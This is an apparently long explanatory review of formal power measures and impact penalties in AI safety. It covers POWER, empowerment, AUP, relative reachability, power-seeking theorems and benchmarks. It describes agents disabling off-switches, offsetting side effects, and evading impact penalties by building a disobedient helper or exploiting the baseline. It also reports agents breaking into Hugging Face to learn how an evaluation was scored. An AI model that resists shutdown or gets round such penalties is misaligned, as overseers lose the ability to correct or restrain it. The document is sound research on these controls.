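The model of behaviour a measure uses affects its results. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who sometimes chooses the wrong option from a menu. Suppose the options are buttons, and the person is ten times as likely to press the one they want as any other particular one. With ζ = 2, their individual power is highest when there are nine buttons. With 20, they would get what they wanted about a third of the time. Empowerment doesn't take these mistakes into account, so it rises from 3.2 bits with nine buttons to 4.3 bits with 20.

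### Different formulas or different descriptions?

Each measure can rank either machine first, depending on what the researcher counts.

| Measure | What counts as different | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER | Every end state has its own reward | 8/9 | 4/5 |
| POWER | Every drink has its own reward | 1/2 | 4/5 |
| Empowerment | The sensor registers drinks and cups | 3 bits | 2 bits |
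| Empowerment | The sensor registers only drinks | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Individual power | Every end state is a goal | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Individual power | Every drink is a goal | 0 bits | 2 bits |

Machine A ranks higher whenever the colour of the cup matters, and B ranks higher whenever only the drink matters. For these machines, the ranking depends less on the choice of formula than on the choice of goals, rewards or sensors. Empowerment as it is usually calculated and individual power for four drinks cover different sets of outcomes, so their different rankings don't show that the formulas conflict.

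Heitzig and Potham warn that the score becomes distorted if some goals come in many more variants than others, or if some are much broader than others. One remedy they discuss is to treat every possible state as a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. But somebody still has to decide how finely the model divides the world into states, and a model that records the colour of the cup puts machine A first again.

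POWER and individual power can rank all states in the same order. Suppose each reward function gives one point for a single goal and nothing for the others, and all goals are equally likely. For a perfectly rational user who makes one choice, POWER is then the average of the capabilities. With ζ = 1, individual power is the logarithm of their sum, so the two rankings match. This agreement supports the hope for a single formalisation, but the fifth condition excludes ζ = 1, and with any higher value the rankings can differ. In the example of food and medicine, the average capability stays at 50 percent after the change, but individual power rises.

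### Goal revelation and the chain of bounds

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected individual power with empowerment through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. It measures how much an observer would learn about a person's goal from seeing what happens. Suppose the observer of someone using machine B initially thinks that all four drinks are equally likely to be what the user wants. The observer is then missing 2 bits of information. If the user always presses the right button, the drink reveals the goal completely, and goal revelation is 2 bits. In general:

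Rev(s) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

G is the person's goal and ξ (xi) is the path of states that follows from s. H(G) is the observer's uncertainty about the goal, in bits, before seeing the path, and H(G | ξ) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that goal revelation always lies between two limits:

floor(s) ≤ Rev(s) ≤ Emp(s)

The upper limit holds because a person's goal can affect the path only through the person's actions. The path therefore cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions can transmit, and empowerment is the most they could transmit. (The full chain has a fourth quantity between revelation and empowerment, the information that the person's actual behaviour transmits.)

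The floor comes from individual power. If people reliably attain the goals they pursue, an observer can guess the goal by looking at which one came about. This only works if no path satisfies two goals. A standard result called Fano's inequality converts the error rate of such guesses into a minimum number of bits. With N equally likely goals, the floor is:

floor(s) = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1), where e = 1 − 2^I(s)/N

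Here e is the highest error rate the observer could have, given individual power I(s), and h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability e. If e is at least as high as the error rate of blind guessing, the floor is zero. For machine B, e is 0, and the floor, goal revelation and empowerment are all 2 bits. For machine A, the floor is 0 and empowerment is 3 bits, so the chain only narrows goal revelation to between 0 and 3 bits.

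Only the floor has to stay below empowerment, not individual power itself. Heitzig and Potham showed that in one-step choices, individual power is at least as high as empowerment if each outcome is a goal, the person is fully rational and ζ = 1. So even though both measures use bits, a person with 2 bits of individual power doesn't necessarily have more influence than one with 1 bit of empowerment.

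The chain guarantees that high individual power comes with high goal revelation, and high goal revelation with high empowerment. The converses are false, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a counterexample to each.

In the first, a person wants to enter one of four rooms, and there is also a board with seven switches. A robot can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or keep the doors locked and let the person use the switches. With the switches, the person has eight options at each of three steps (flip one of the seven or wait), which makes 512 possible paths, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors unlocked, the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three steps or never enter any, which makes only 13 paths, or about 3.7 bits. Empowerment is therefore much higher when the person cannot enter any of the rooms, and adding switches or steps can widen the gap without limit.

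In the second counterexample, somebody rewires machine B so that the coffee button delivers tea, the tea button delivers soup, and so on. If the user keeps pressing the button for the drink they want, an observer who knows the wiring can still work out the goal from the drink. Goal revelation and empowerment both stay at 2 bits, but the user never gets what they want. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate a version with two goals, in which the correct wiring works 90 percent of the time. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits with either wiring, but the floor drops from 0.53 bits to 0 with the wrong wiring.

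A real user would probably learn the new wiring after a few wrong drinks and be as powerful as before. The low score from individual power depends on the assumption that the user doesn't learn. That assumption seems right for a control panel that someone uses once in an emergency, but too pessimistic for a machine that the same people use every day.

### How often the measures agree in simulations

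The counterexamples show that the measures can disagree badly, but not how often they do. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person could choose one of eight actions, and each action led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to attain the goal they were pursuing.

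The chain of bounds necessarily held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. Individual power averaged 1.23, well above empowerment.

The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8 percent of environments, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8 percent. The floor ranks these states in the same order as individual power, so the second figure also applies to goal revelation and individual power. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 percent of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip, although the comparison fairly describes the percentages.

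When the measures ranked different states highest, the differences were usually small. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the state with the highest goal revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. Over all 50 states, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between empowerment and the floor was 0.58, so the two measures put about 79 percent of all pairs of states in the same order. That may be good enough for a rough comparison of situations, but it is less reassuring if a system searches for the state with the best score.

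There are also reasons to expect less agreement in other environments. These environments contained no useless switches and no mixed-up controls, so neither counterexample could occur. Agreement also fell as the environments grew. The rank correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions, but 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions, and any realistic environment is far larger. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues computed individual power with ζ = 1, a value that Heitzig and Potham's conditions exclude, and didn't include POWER in the comparison.

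### Can any measure rank every situation?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proves that there is a limit to how far a better formula could avoid these disagreements, at least for measures meant to predict what agents with unknown goals will do.

Tarsney considers agents that maximise expected utility, meaning that they choose the option whose outcomes they value most on average. Nothing is known about their goals except that they are not indifferent between all outcomes. A random process assigns the utilities, without favouring any outcome in advance or ruling out any range of utilities. A ranking of situations by power is useful for prediction if such an agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one, whatever the details of the random process.

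Some rankings meet this standard. One example ranks a situation above another only when it offers everything the other offers and more. A random agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked situation. But most real choices involve trade-offs, which such a ranking doesn't cover. Tarsney proves that no ranking that covers every pair of situations can meet the standard.

To see why, suppose a film club draws lots to choose one of three films, and a member can choose between two privileges. With a *veto*, the member removes one film, and the other two have a chance of 1/2 each. With a *boost*, the member raises one film's chance to 3/5, and the other two have 1/5 each.

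A member who is easy to please dislikes one film, with a utility of 0, and is happy with the other two, with a utility of 1. The veto guarantees this member a utility of 1, while the boost gives an average of 4/5. A member who is hard to please likes only one film, so the veto is worth 1/2 and the boost 3/5. Most members will therefore choose the veto if the random process mostly produces members who are easy to please, and the boost if it mostly produces members who are hard to please. So any measure that ranks one privilege as giving more power makes a wrong prediction in one of these cases. Ranking them equal is wrong in both cases, because it implies that the privileges are equally popular.

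POWER, empowerment and individual power still each give a number for both privileges, but they disagree about which privilege gives more power. With independent random utilities between 0 and 1, POWER is 0.625 for the veto and 0.6 for the boost. Empowerment is also higher for the veto, at 0.58 bits compared with 0.21 bits for the boost. Individual power, with ζ = 2 and each film as a goal, is higher for the boost, at 0.11 bits compared with −0.42 bits for the veto.

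All three calculations treat the three films as distinct outcomes, so this disagreement, unlike the one about the drinks machines, doesn't come from describing the situation differently. The boost gives more individual power than the veto because each goal is to see one particular film, and only one of the three outcomes meets it. If each goal were instead to avoid one particular film, the veto would give more individual power, with 1.58 bits against 0.94 for the boost.

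Tarsney's result shows that a measure of power that gives every situation a number must rest on some assumption about goals, and that this assumption can determine how the situations rank. It does not show that such measures are useless. How serious the problem is depends on how much researchers know about the goals involved. It is a real obstacle to predicting the behaviour of a future AI system whose goals are unknown. Researchers have less reason to assume complete ignorance about people's goals, since nearly everyone wants food, health and some say over their own life. A researcher who measures human power can include such goals in the measure and defend the choice.

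### Near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get the outcome it likes best, so no other situation could be better for it, whatever its preferences. Expected utility changes gradually as the available options change, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is almost as attractive.

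The three measures also agree when the member of the film club can simply choose the film. POWER would then rise to 3/4, and empowerment and individual power would both be 1.58 bits, each the highest value possible with three films. Disagreements about formulas therefore matter least when one system could do almost anything, which is the scenario that most worries many AI safety researchers. Tarsney thinks power-seeking will be harder to predict if AI systems operate in a world with many competing actors, where nobody can expect anything like absolute power and pursuing power is risky.

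More than one person can have absolute power at the same time. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings and are so deferential that they would go along with any suggestion. Each of them could get any pizza, so each has absolute power over the order. If two of them insisted on different toppings, they could no longer both have it.

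## What must a power measure do inside an impact penalty?

To restrain one particular robot, a designer only needs to compare, at each step, what the robot could achieve after the action it is considering with what it could achieve otherwise. The measure doesn't have to rank every situation for every possible agent. This comparison is easier than predicting what agents with unknown goals will do, but it has its own requirements.

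### What the job requires

The penalty must be a formula that a machine can evaluate at every step, and it must depend on the change in power, not the level. If the designer subtracted the office robot's total power from its reward, a robot that started the day with a full battery and a ring of keys would be penalized for them at every step. It could improve its score by draining its battery and throwing away the keys. A penalty on the difference in power from a baseline avoids this.

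Many changes, such as clocks advancing and people eating lunch, are harmless or at least have nothing to do with the robot. If the penalty counts such changes, the robot has a reason to prevent them.

An impact penalty must leave the task worth doing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that breaks a vase on the shortest path across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both changes are irreversible, so a rule against irreversible change would forbid making the omelette no matter how much someone wanted it. A penalty can instead be large enough to outweigh the few seconds saved by breaking the vase but smaller than the reward for the omelette.

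The hardest requirement comes from Goodhart's law. The measure has to stay accurate while the robot searches for actions that score well on it.

### AUP step by step

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) presents AUP, which is designed to meet these requirements without telling the agent what counts as damage. The designer supplies the task reward R and a set of auxiliary rewards. For each auxiliary reward i, the agent learns a *Q-value*, Q_i(s, a), the total discounted reward it could earn if it took action a in state s and then acted optimally for that reward.

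Writing ∅ for doing nothing, the method has three formulas:

penalty(s, a) = the sum over all i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

scale(s) = the sum over all i of Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, one for watering the plants in the meeting room and one for sorting the post. If the robot does nothing for a step, its Q-values are 4 and 6. If it picks up the meeting-room key on its way to the kitchen, they are 7 and 6. The penalty is |7 − 4| + |6 − 6| = 3, and the scale is 4 + 6 = 10. With a task reward of 0.5 for the step and a λ (lambda) of 2, the action scores 0.5 − 2 × 3/10 = −0.1. Doing nothing has no penalty and, let us assume, no task reward, so it scores 0 and wins. (The robot maximises its total score over time, so it could still accept −0.1 now if the key led to a large enough reward later.)

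The penalty is divided by the scale because the units of a reward function are arbitrary. If the designer multiplied both auxiliary rewards by ten, the penalty would be 30 and the scale 100, and the action would still score −0.1. But the scale doesn't remove every arbitrary choice. If the designer added a constant to both rewards that raised every Q-value by 10, the penalty would still be 3 but the scale would be 30. The action would then score 0.3, and the robot would take the key. Turner and colleagues suggest dividing instead by the penalty for some mild action, which avoids this problem.

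A higher weight λ makes the agent more cautious. With a λ of 1 instead of 2, taking the key would score 0.2. In Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent with a λ above 1 never reached the goal, because doing so ended the episode and reduced every auxiliary value to zero. The penalty then equalled the scale, so a goal worth 1 point brought 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is above 1. A designer can start with a high λ and lower it until the agent does something useful.

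This procedure depends on the designer stopping in time. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner said he expected competition to push companies to allow their systems a little more impact than their rivals did, until one company allowed too much. A better formula would not remove that pressure.

### Penalising change or penalising gains

AUP penalises losses as well as gains. If the robot jams the meeting-room door and its first Q-value falls from 4 to 1, the penalty is again 3 and the action again scores −0.1. If AUP penalised only gains, the penalty would be zero and the robot would jam the door for a score of 0.5.

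The table shows how three actions score under four versions of the penalty. Each action has a task reward of 0.5. In the third action, the robot swaps its mail-room key for the meeting-room key.

| Action | Q-values | All changes (AUP) | Gains only | Losses only | Change in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 7 and 6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Jam the door | 1 and 6 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
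| Swap keys | 7 and 3 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 |

Preventing side effects and preventing power gains are therefore different aims. A designer needs to penalize losses to stop a robot from breaking doors, and gains to stop it from collecting keys. AUP penalizes both, but the size of the penalty doesn't show which occurred, so a high penalty is not evidence that an agent was seeking power.

POWER is an average over reward functions, so a penalty on changes in POWER would work like the last column and allow the swap. Krakovna and colleagues raise the same problem for empowerment. If an agent destroys one thing and makes another available, it may be able to reach as many states as before, so its empowerment may not change. A single number for total power is thus a poor choice for preventing side effects, even if it describes the agent's power well.

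Turner and colleagues penalise gains in an agent's ability to earn auxiliary rewards, even though such gains are not harmful in themselves, because of how the agent might respond to shutdown. An agent that is about to be switched off will soon be unable to earn any auxiliary reward. If it disables the off-switch, its auxiliary Q-values are much higher than they would have been. A penalty on losses alone would be zero in this case, but a penalty on gains would be large and would discourage the agent from disabling the switch.

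However, the penalty also discourages welcome gains. If the office robot repaired a broken lift, it would be penalised because it could then reach more rooms.

### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

Krakovna and colleagues had proposed a similar penalty, *relative reachability*, before AUP. It averages, over all states, how much harder each has become to reach:

RR(s; s′) = the average over all states x of max(reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

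Here s is the current state and s′ is the baseline state. The function reach(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already in x, falls towards 0 as the time the agent would need to get there increases, and is 0 if the agent can never reach x.

Earlier methods penalized the agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline state. Once a robot had broken one vase, it could not return, so breaking more vases added no penalty. Relative reachability does add a penalty for each further vase. A room with three vases, each whole or broken, has eight possible states. If we ignore travel time, breaking one vase puts four of those states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the third raises it to 0.875. The robot therefore still has a reason to spare the second and third vases, although the third adds only 0.125.

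Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP in which each auxiliary reward gives one point for reaching one particular state, and only losses count. It also takes more computation. In a world with 1,000 states, it needs a reachability value for each of a million pairs of states, while AUP needs one set of Q-values for each auxiliary reward.

Krakovna and colleagues separated the choice of how to measure a change from the choice of baseline to compare against, and found that each can cause its own failures. They considered three baselines.

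The *starting state* is the simplest baseline. It works if nothing but the agent changes the environment, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to interfere with everyone else. In a small simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, the agent can no longer reach any state with the sushi. With this baseline, agents with relative reachability or AUP-style penalties took the dish off the belt to prevent this.

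The *inaction* baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But suppose the agent's task is to save a vase from falling off a conveyor belt. The vase is broken in the baseline, so the agent is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. It can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalty. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

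The *stepwise inaction* baseline, which AUP uses, compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized only once for rescuing the vase and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

A one-step comparison can miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is one point for each step the agent remains on, with a discount of 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives a Q-value of 250. Doing nothing now gives 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing. The remedy is a *rollout*, a forecast of what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for several steps. The method compares this with a forecast of doing nothing throughout,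 which ends in shutdown, so the penalty becomes large.

### The original gridworld comparison

Turner and colleagues tested these choices in 2019 in five tiny grid worlds. Apart from the world with the crate, they were as follows:

- A person paces back and forth, and the agent should not bump into them.
- An off-switch will stop the agent unless the agent disables it, and the agent should leave it alone.
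- A vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent should rescue it without putting it back.
- A pallet is on its way to a person, and the agent should not block it.

The agent earned 1 point for its task. The researchers deducted 2 points from its final evaluation for the side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction. AUP used 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards and a λ of 0.67.

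| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | failed | failed | failed | passed | passed |
| Relative reachability | passed | passed | failed | failed | passed |
| AUP with rollouts | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| AUP without rollouts | passed | passed | failed | passed | passed |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | passed | passed | failed | passed | failed |
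| AUP, inaction baseline | passed | passed | passed | failed | passed |
| AUP, losses only | passed | passed | failed | passed | passed |

AUP did better than relative reachability, but the other rows suggest that the auxiliary rewards were not the reason. The relative reachability penalty tested here used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and AUP failed in the same worlds when it had the same features. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five with their baseline and a penalty on every change. Krakovna and colleagues' experiments partly support this. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the off-switch when either kind of penalty counted only losses, and left it alone when the penalty counted all differences.

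The version of AUP that passed all five tests used a perfect model of its world to forecast up to nine steps ahead, an advantage few real agents would have. The version that learned only from experience failed the off-switch test. The researchers built each world to expose one known kind of failure, so passing all five is good evidence that AUP avoids those failures but only weak evidence that it avoids others.

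### What researchers have tested since

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. So they gave the agent a bonus for remaining able to carry out randomly chosen future tasks. To prevent interference, they counted each task only to the extent that an agent that had done nothing from the start could also have completed it. They proved that with this baseline the bonus gives the agent no reason to interfere if nothing in the environment depends on chance.

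In the sushi restaurant, the agent took the dish in every episode without the baseline and never with it. In a puzzle with two boxes, an agent with no bonus pushed both boxes where it could not retrieve them. An agent with a bonus for being able to return to the start did the same, because collecting the coins its task required had already made returning impossible. The agent with the future-task bonus left both boxes retrievable.

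These results come from an exact calculation, which ran out of memory on a puzzle with three boxes. A neural network could approximate the bonus there, which reduced side effects from three per episode to about one but did not eliminate them. On the two-box puzzle, the agent averaged about 0.5 side effects per episode with the approximation and none with the exact calculation.

Turner later tried AUP in larger simulated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the penalty to language-model agents by replacing Q-values with scores from other models and adjusting λ automatically as harm occurs. These scores can represent any concern an overseer has, so the method may no longer measure power.

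By 2021 Turner had become less hopeful that an impact penalty could make a very capable system safe. One reason, Turner told AXRP, was that a penalty doesn't address *inner alignment*, the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective its designers gave it. Even a perfect penalty is only part of that objective, which the system may not end up pursuing.

### Exploiting the baseline

Stepwise inaction prevents offsetting, but sometimes an agent ought to undo what it has done. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase becomes the default outcome, and the agent can walk away without further penalty.

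With AUP the incentive is even worse. Suppose the agent gets a penalty of 2 for opening the door, because this leads to the loss of the vase. If it then closes the door, it saves a vase that would otherwise have broken, which is also a change from the default, so it gets another penalty of 2. Its total penalty is 4 if it protects the vase and 2 if it lets the vase break.

Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, which gives it a reason to close the door. But this brings back the danger of offsetting. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, gave the extreme example of a system that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed. He suggested two ways to tell good offsetting from bad. The system could undo the effects of the wind but not those of people's decisions, or it could undo the effects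 of steps toward its goal, such as opening a door, but not those of the goal itself. Turner thought both might work in practice but could probably be exploited in unusual cases.

Doing nothing may also be a terrible baseline. If a self-driving car on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that spilling coffee in the car would then carry no penalty, because the coffee would have spilled anyway. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline, but it is specific to driving. The designer therefore still has to supply some knowledge of the task, and a more capable agent can gain more from a mistake in that knowledge.

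### Passing power to a helper

AUP's Q-values describe what the agent itself could achieve. Suppose the office robot builds a second machine, gives it a master key and sets it to keep the kitchen clean by any means. If the second machine would obey the robot, the robot could also use it to water the plants. The robot's auxiliary values would rise, and the penalty would include the gain.

But the robot could build a helper that disobeys. The helper could pursue the kitchen task while keeping the robot exactly as capable as it would have been otherwise. The robot's Q-values would stay at 4 and 6 whatever it did next. The penalty would be zero, even if the helper locked the staff out of the building to keep the kitchen clean.

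One reply is to replace the auxiliary rewards with the task reward. The robot builds the helper to get a cleaner kitchen, so building it should raise a measure of how clean the robot could get the kitchen. Turner described such an idea to AXRP, in which the agent would be penalized for greatly increasing its ability to achieve its main goal but not for simply achieving it.

This closes the original loophole but creates a new one. Once the helper is at work, the kitchen will be clean whether or not the robot acts, so comparing an action with doing nothing gives a difference of zero. The robot could even avoid a penalty for every step of building the helper. It could program the helper to wait one step if finished on time and to start at once if finished a step late, so that pausing construction for a step would make no difference to the kitchen. The revised penalty would also no longer protect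 a vase unrelated to the kitchen.

A designer could instead count the helper's abilities as the robot's own. That works for a machine the robot has visibly built, but is harder to apply to a program the robot has altered or a person it has persuaded. The penalty would need a rule for whose power counts as the robot's.

A second reply is that only a very capable agent could carry out such a plan. The grid worlds contain nothing from which an agent could build a helper, so the experiments provide no evidence either way. This reply may justify using AUP on a cleaning robot, but it gives little reason to rely on AUP for a system that might outwit its designers, where preventing power gains matters most.

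### The agent's options and people's options

When a robot breaks a vase, the people who owned the vase are worse off. AUP instead measures the robot's lost ability to earn rewards that involve the vase. Filan asked Turner why the measure should be based on the robot's abilities. Turner's answer was partly practical, since a designer knows which actions the robot can take but would find it much harder to list the actions open to a person.

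Turner also argued that the two kinds of ability are linked. If people can redirect the robot, and the robot can still do what they really want, that limits how much they can lose. The link is imperfect, since a robot might have abilities that are useful only to itself. It also fails if the robot resists correction, because people then can't use the abilities it has preserved. AUP can help by penalizing the robot for avoiding shutdown, but Turner did not think that a sufficiently capable AUP agent would be reliably correctable.

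*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) likewise observes that AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options, and it prioritizes possible harm to others instead. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, had earlier proposed adding other people's expected future rewards to the agent's own. In one of their examples, an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around all day. This leaves the agent's own options intact but prevents anyone else from using the tool.

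In one version of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' method, the agent loses reward if it leaves others worse off than at the start, but gains nothing for leaving them better off. This partly avoids the helper problem, because locked-out staff count as a loss whoever locked the door. But the designer has to provide guesses about what other people value and how well they will be able to attain it. The researchers also warn that an agent might do harm and then just enough good to balance it.

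Protecting people's power doesn't necessarily limit the agent's. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* describes a system that opens a series of boxes for a person. Each box contains switches that control parts of the world, and the person can use only some of them. Suppose each box has ten switches and the person can use four. The system hands over those four and keeps the other six, because handing those over too would delay the next box. After five boxes, the person controls 20 switches and the system 30. The person gains power at every step, so a penalty on losses of human power would be zero throughout. A designer who doesn't want the system to hold those 30 switches needs a separate penalty on its gains.

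## What must a measure do to detect power-seeking behaviour?

Someone who tests a finished system usually doesn't know its goals and has to judge it by what it does, whereas the designer of an impact penalty knows the robot's task and can calculate what the robot could achieve.

Suppose a tester asks the office robot to clean the kitchen and then finds that it has taken the meeting-room key. The robot may have needed the mop from the meeting room, confused the key with another one, or taken the key because access to more rooms is useful for almost anything. Only the last explanation makes this power-seeking, but the robot's POWER rises by the same amount in all three cases.

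### What the job requires

The tester can't rely on the system to reveal its goals, because a system that wanted power might have a reason to hide that goal. Ranking every situation by power wouldn't solve this problem, because Tarsney proved that no such ranking reliably predicts the choices of agents with unknown goals.

The tester also needs a baseline of what the task requires, to identify behaviour that goes beyond it. AUP's baseline of doing nothing is little help here, because a robot that has to fetch a mop must open the door, which already departs from that baseline. People may disagree about what the task requires. For example, a careful robot might keep the key for an hour so that it can put the mop back.

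A test of propensity must also account for ability. A robot that cannot pick up keys will never take one it doesn't need, even if it is inclined to. The tester therefore has to know that the robot can pick up a key, give it some reason to take one, and make sure that it can finish the job without one. A clumsy robot may take keys by mistake, which can make it seem more inclined to take them than it is.

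Even a deliberate and unnecessary acquisition may serve a narrow purpose. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an evaluation was scored. A break-in with that purpose can still do harm, and it still fits instrumental convergence, which is about power as a means to other ends. But knowing the purpose helps predict what the same agents would do where there is no score to learn about.

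Finally, a detector must raise very few false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare.

### Why the power-seeking theorems are not detectors

The theorem by Turner and colleagues about avoiding shutdown doesn't remove the need for a test, as a small example shows. Suppose the robot's day can end in four ways, all equally quick to reach: someone switches it off, or it parks for good in the kitchen, the corridor or the mail room. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 to these outcomes. In 6 of them, being switched off has the highest reward, so the robot accepts it. In the other 18, the robot does better by staying on.

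The general theorem, as Thorstad restates it, compares actions by the same kind of count that ranked the drinks machines by POWER. One action ranks above another if it makes available a copy of every future that the other does, provided that the agent can't reach these futures any other way. In the example, any of the three parking places can stand in for the off state, so staying on ranks higher.

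The count doesn't show which rewards a particular robot has, and it doesn't distinguish harmless from harmful ways of keeping options open. A robot that stays on because nobody has told it to stop counts the same as one that blocks the off-switch.

In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result to agents that are not optimal. Suppose the robot picks at random between its two best outcomes. Being switched off is one of those two in 12 of the 24 assignments, where the robot accepts it half the time, and in the other 12 it never does. So in every assignment, staying on is at least as likely as being switched off. The result requires the decision process to be *retargetable*, meaning that a change in the rewards can redirect it to a different outcome, and it requires more outcomes to be available if the robot stays on. The extension covers agents that make random errors, agents that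 settle for a good enough outcome and, under some modelling assumptions, systems trained by reinforcement learning. It doesn't cover a robot that returns to its dock at six o'clock whatever its rewards are.

Turner has since called the focus on optimal policies misleading. Developers use rewards to adjust a system's behaviour during training, but this does not necessarily make the system seek reward. A robot trained with rewards for clean kitchens might acquire a habit of wiping counters and have no reason to resist being switched off. Turner still finds the theorems informative about agents that choose actions for their outcomes, such as the number of diamonds produced.

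### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad is more sceptical and begins by distinguishing between finding power useful and pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system with several values might likewise turn down power it could use. This is a fair objection to inferring behaviour from usefulness, but it depends on the system having such values and giving them enough weight.

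Thorstad sought evidence that language models have moral constraints by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about propensity, because a model may act differently from its answer to a hypothetical question when it has real tools and is failing at its task.

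Another objection is that the number of ways to reassign values that favour bad behaviour may be poor evidence of how likely that behaviour is. Thorstad imagines meeting an old lady who wants to cross the street, and values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would produce a robber. If blackmail and murder are also possible, many more reassignments favour a crime, but Thorstad is no more likely to commit one. A person's upbringing may make most of the bad reassignments improbable, and training might do the same for an AI system.

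Turner has offered a different argument that partly answers this. Designers usually write reward functions that let an agent keep earning points, so under many of the rewards people would actually use, an agent gets more reward by staying in operation. This argument is about realistic rewards, whereas the earlier one counts all possible rewards equally. It seems a better basis for expecting systems to avoid shutdown, but experiments are still needed to find out whether trained systems pursue those rewards at all.

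Thorstad also proposes replacing the off state with *Dreamland*, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reassignments favour going there. Developers could then remove the danger by offering their systems a Dreamland. Alternatively, a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same, and we could infer little about what it will do from the number of states.

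The second possibility seems right, because extra options don't help an agent if they have no bearing on its goal. A robot that wants a clean kitchen gains nothing from having a thousand ways to count sheep, and nothing from being switched off. It would still have a reason to avoid both, but because of what it wants rather than the number of states.

Thorstad points out that the theorem doesn't show that AI systems will disempower people. This matters less to a tester, because a system that resists shutdown is worth catching whatever its larger aims are. The theorems can therefore help testers decide what to look for, such as resistance to shutdown, even though they provide no evidence that a particular system behaves this way.

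### How tests define power

Researchers have built several tests, or *benchmarks*, for this behaviour in language models, and they use different definitions of power.

Alexander Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, one of the earlier benchmarks, in 2023. It uses text-based games annotated with the consequences of each choice, including whether it gives the player power. InstrumentalEval, which Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025, uses a second language model to judge whether each response is an example of instrumental convergence, but does not score power itself.

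*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's power as the set of tools available to it in a given state. Its PowerSeeking Bench contains 112 prompts and 80 simulated tools in eight risk categories, such as obtaining protected accounts or turning off security monitoring. The prompts tell the agent to put efficiency before safety. The agent then meets an obstacle, such as being refused permission, and must choose between failing the task and gaining access it shouldn't have. GPT-4o judges the result against a list of dangerous steps and a safe alternative, such as asking a person for authorisation.

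| Test | What counts as seeking power | How the test separates need from excess |
|---|---|---|
| MACHIAVELLI | Choosing the option with the more power-seeking consequences in the story | The label records consequences, not need |
| InstrumentalEval | A response that a judge considers an example of instrumental convergence | The judge decides |
| PowerSeeking Bench | Gaining tools and then using them in a dangerous way | Comparison with a safe way of handling the task |
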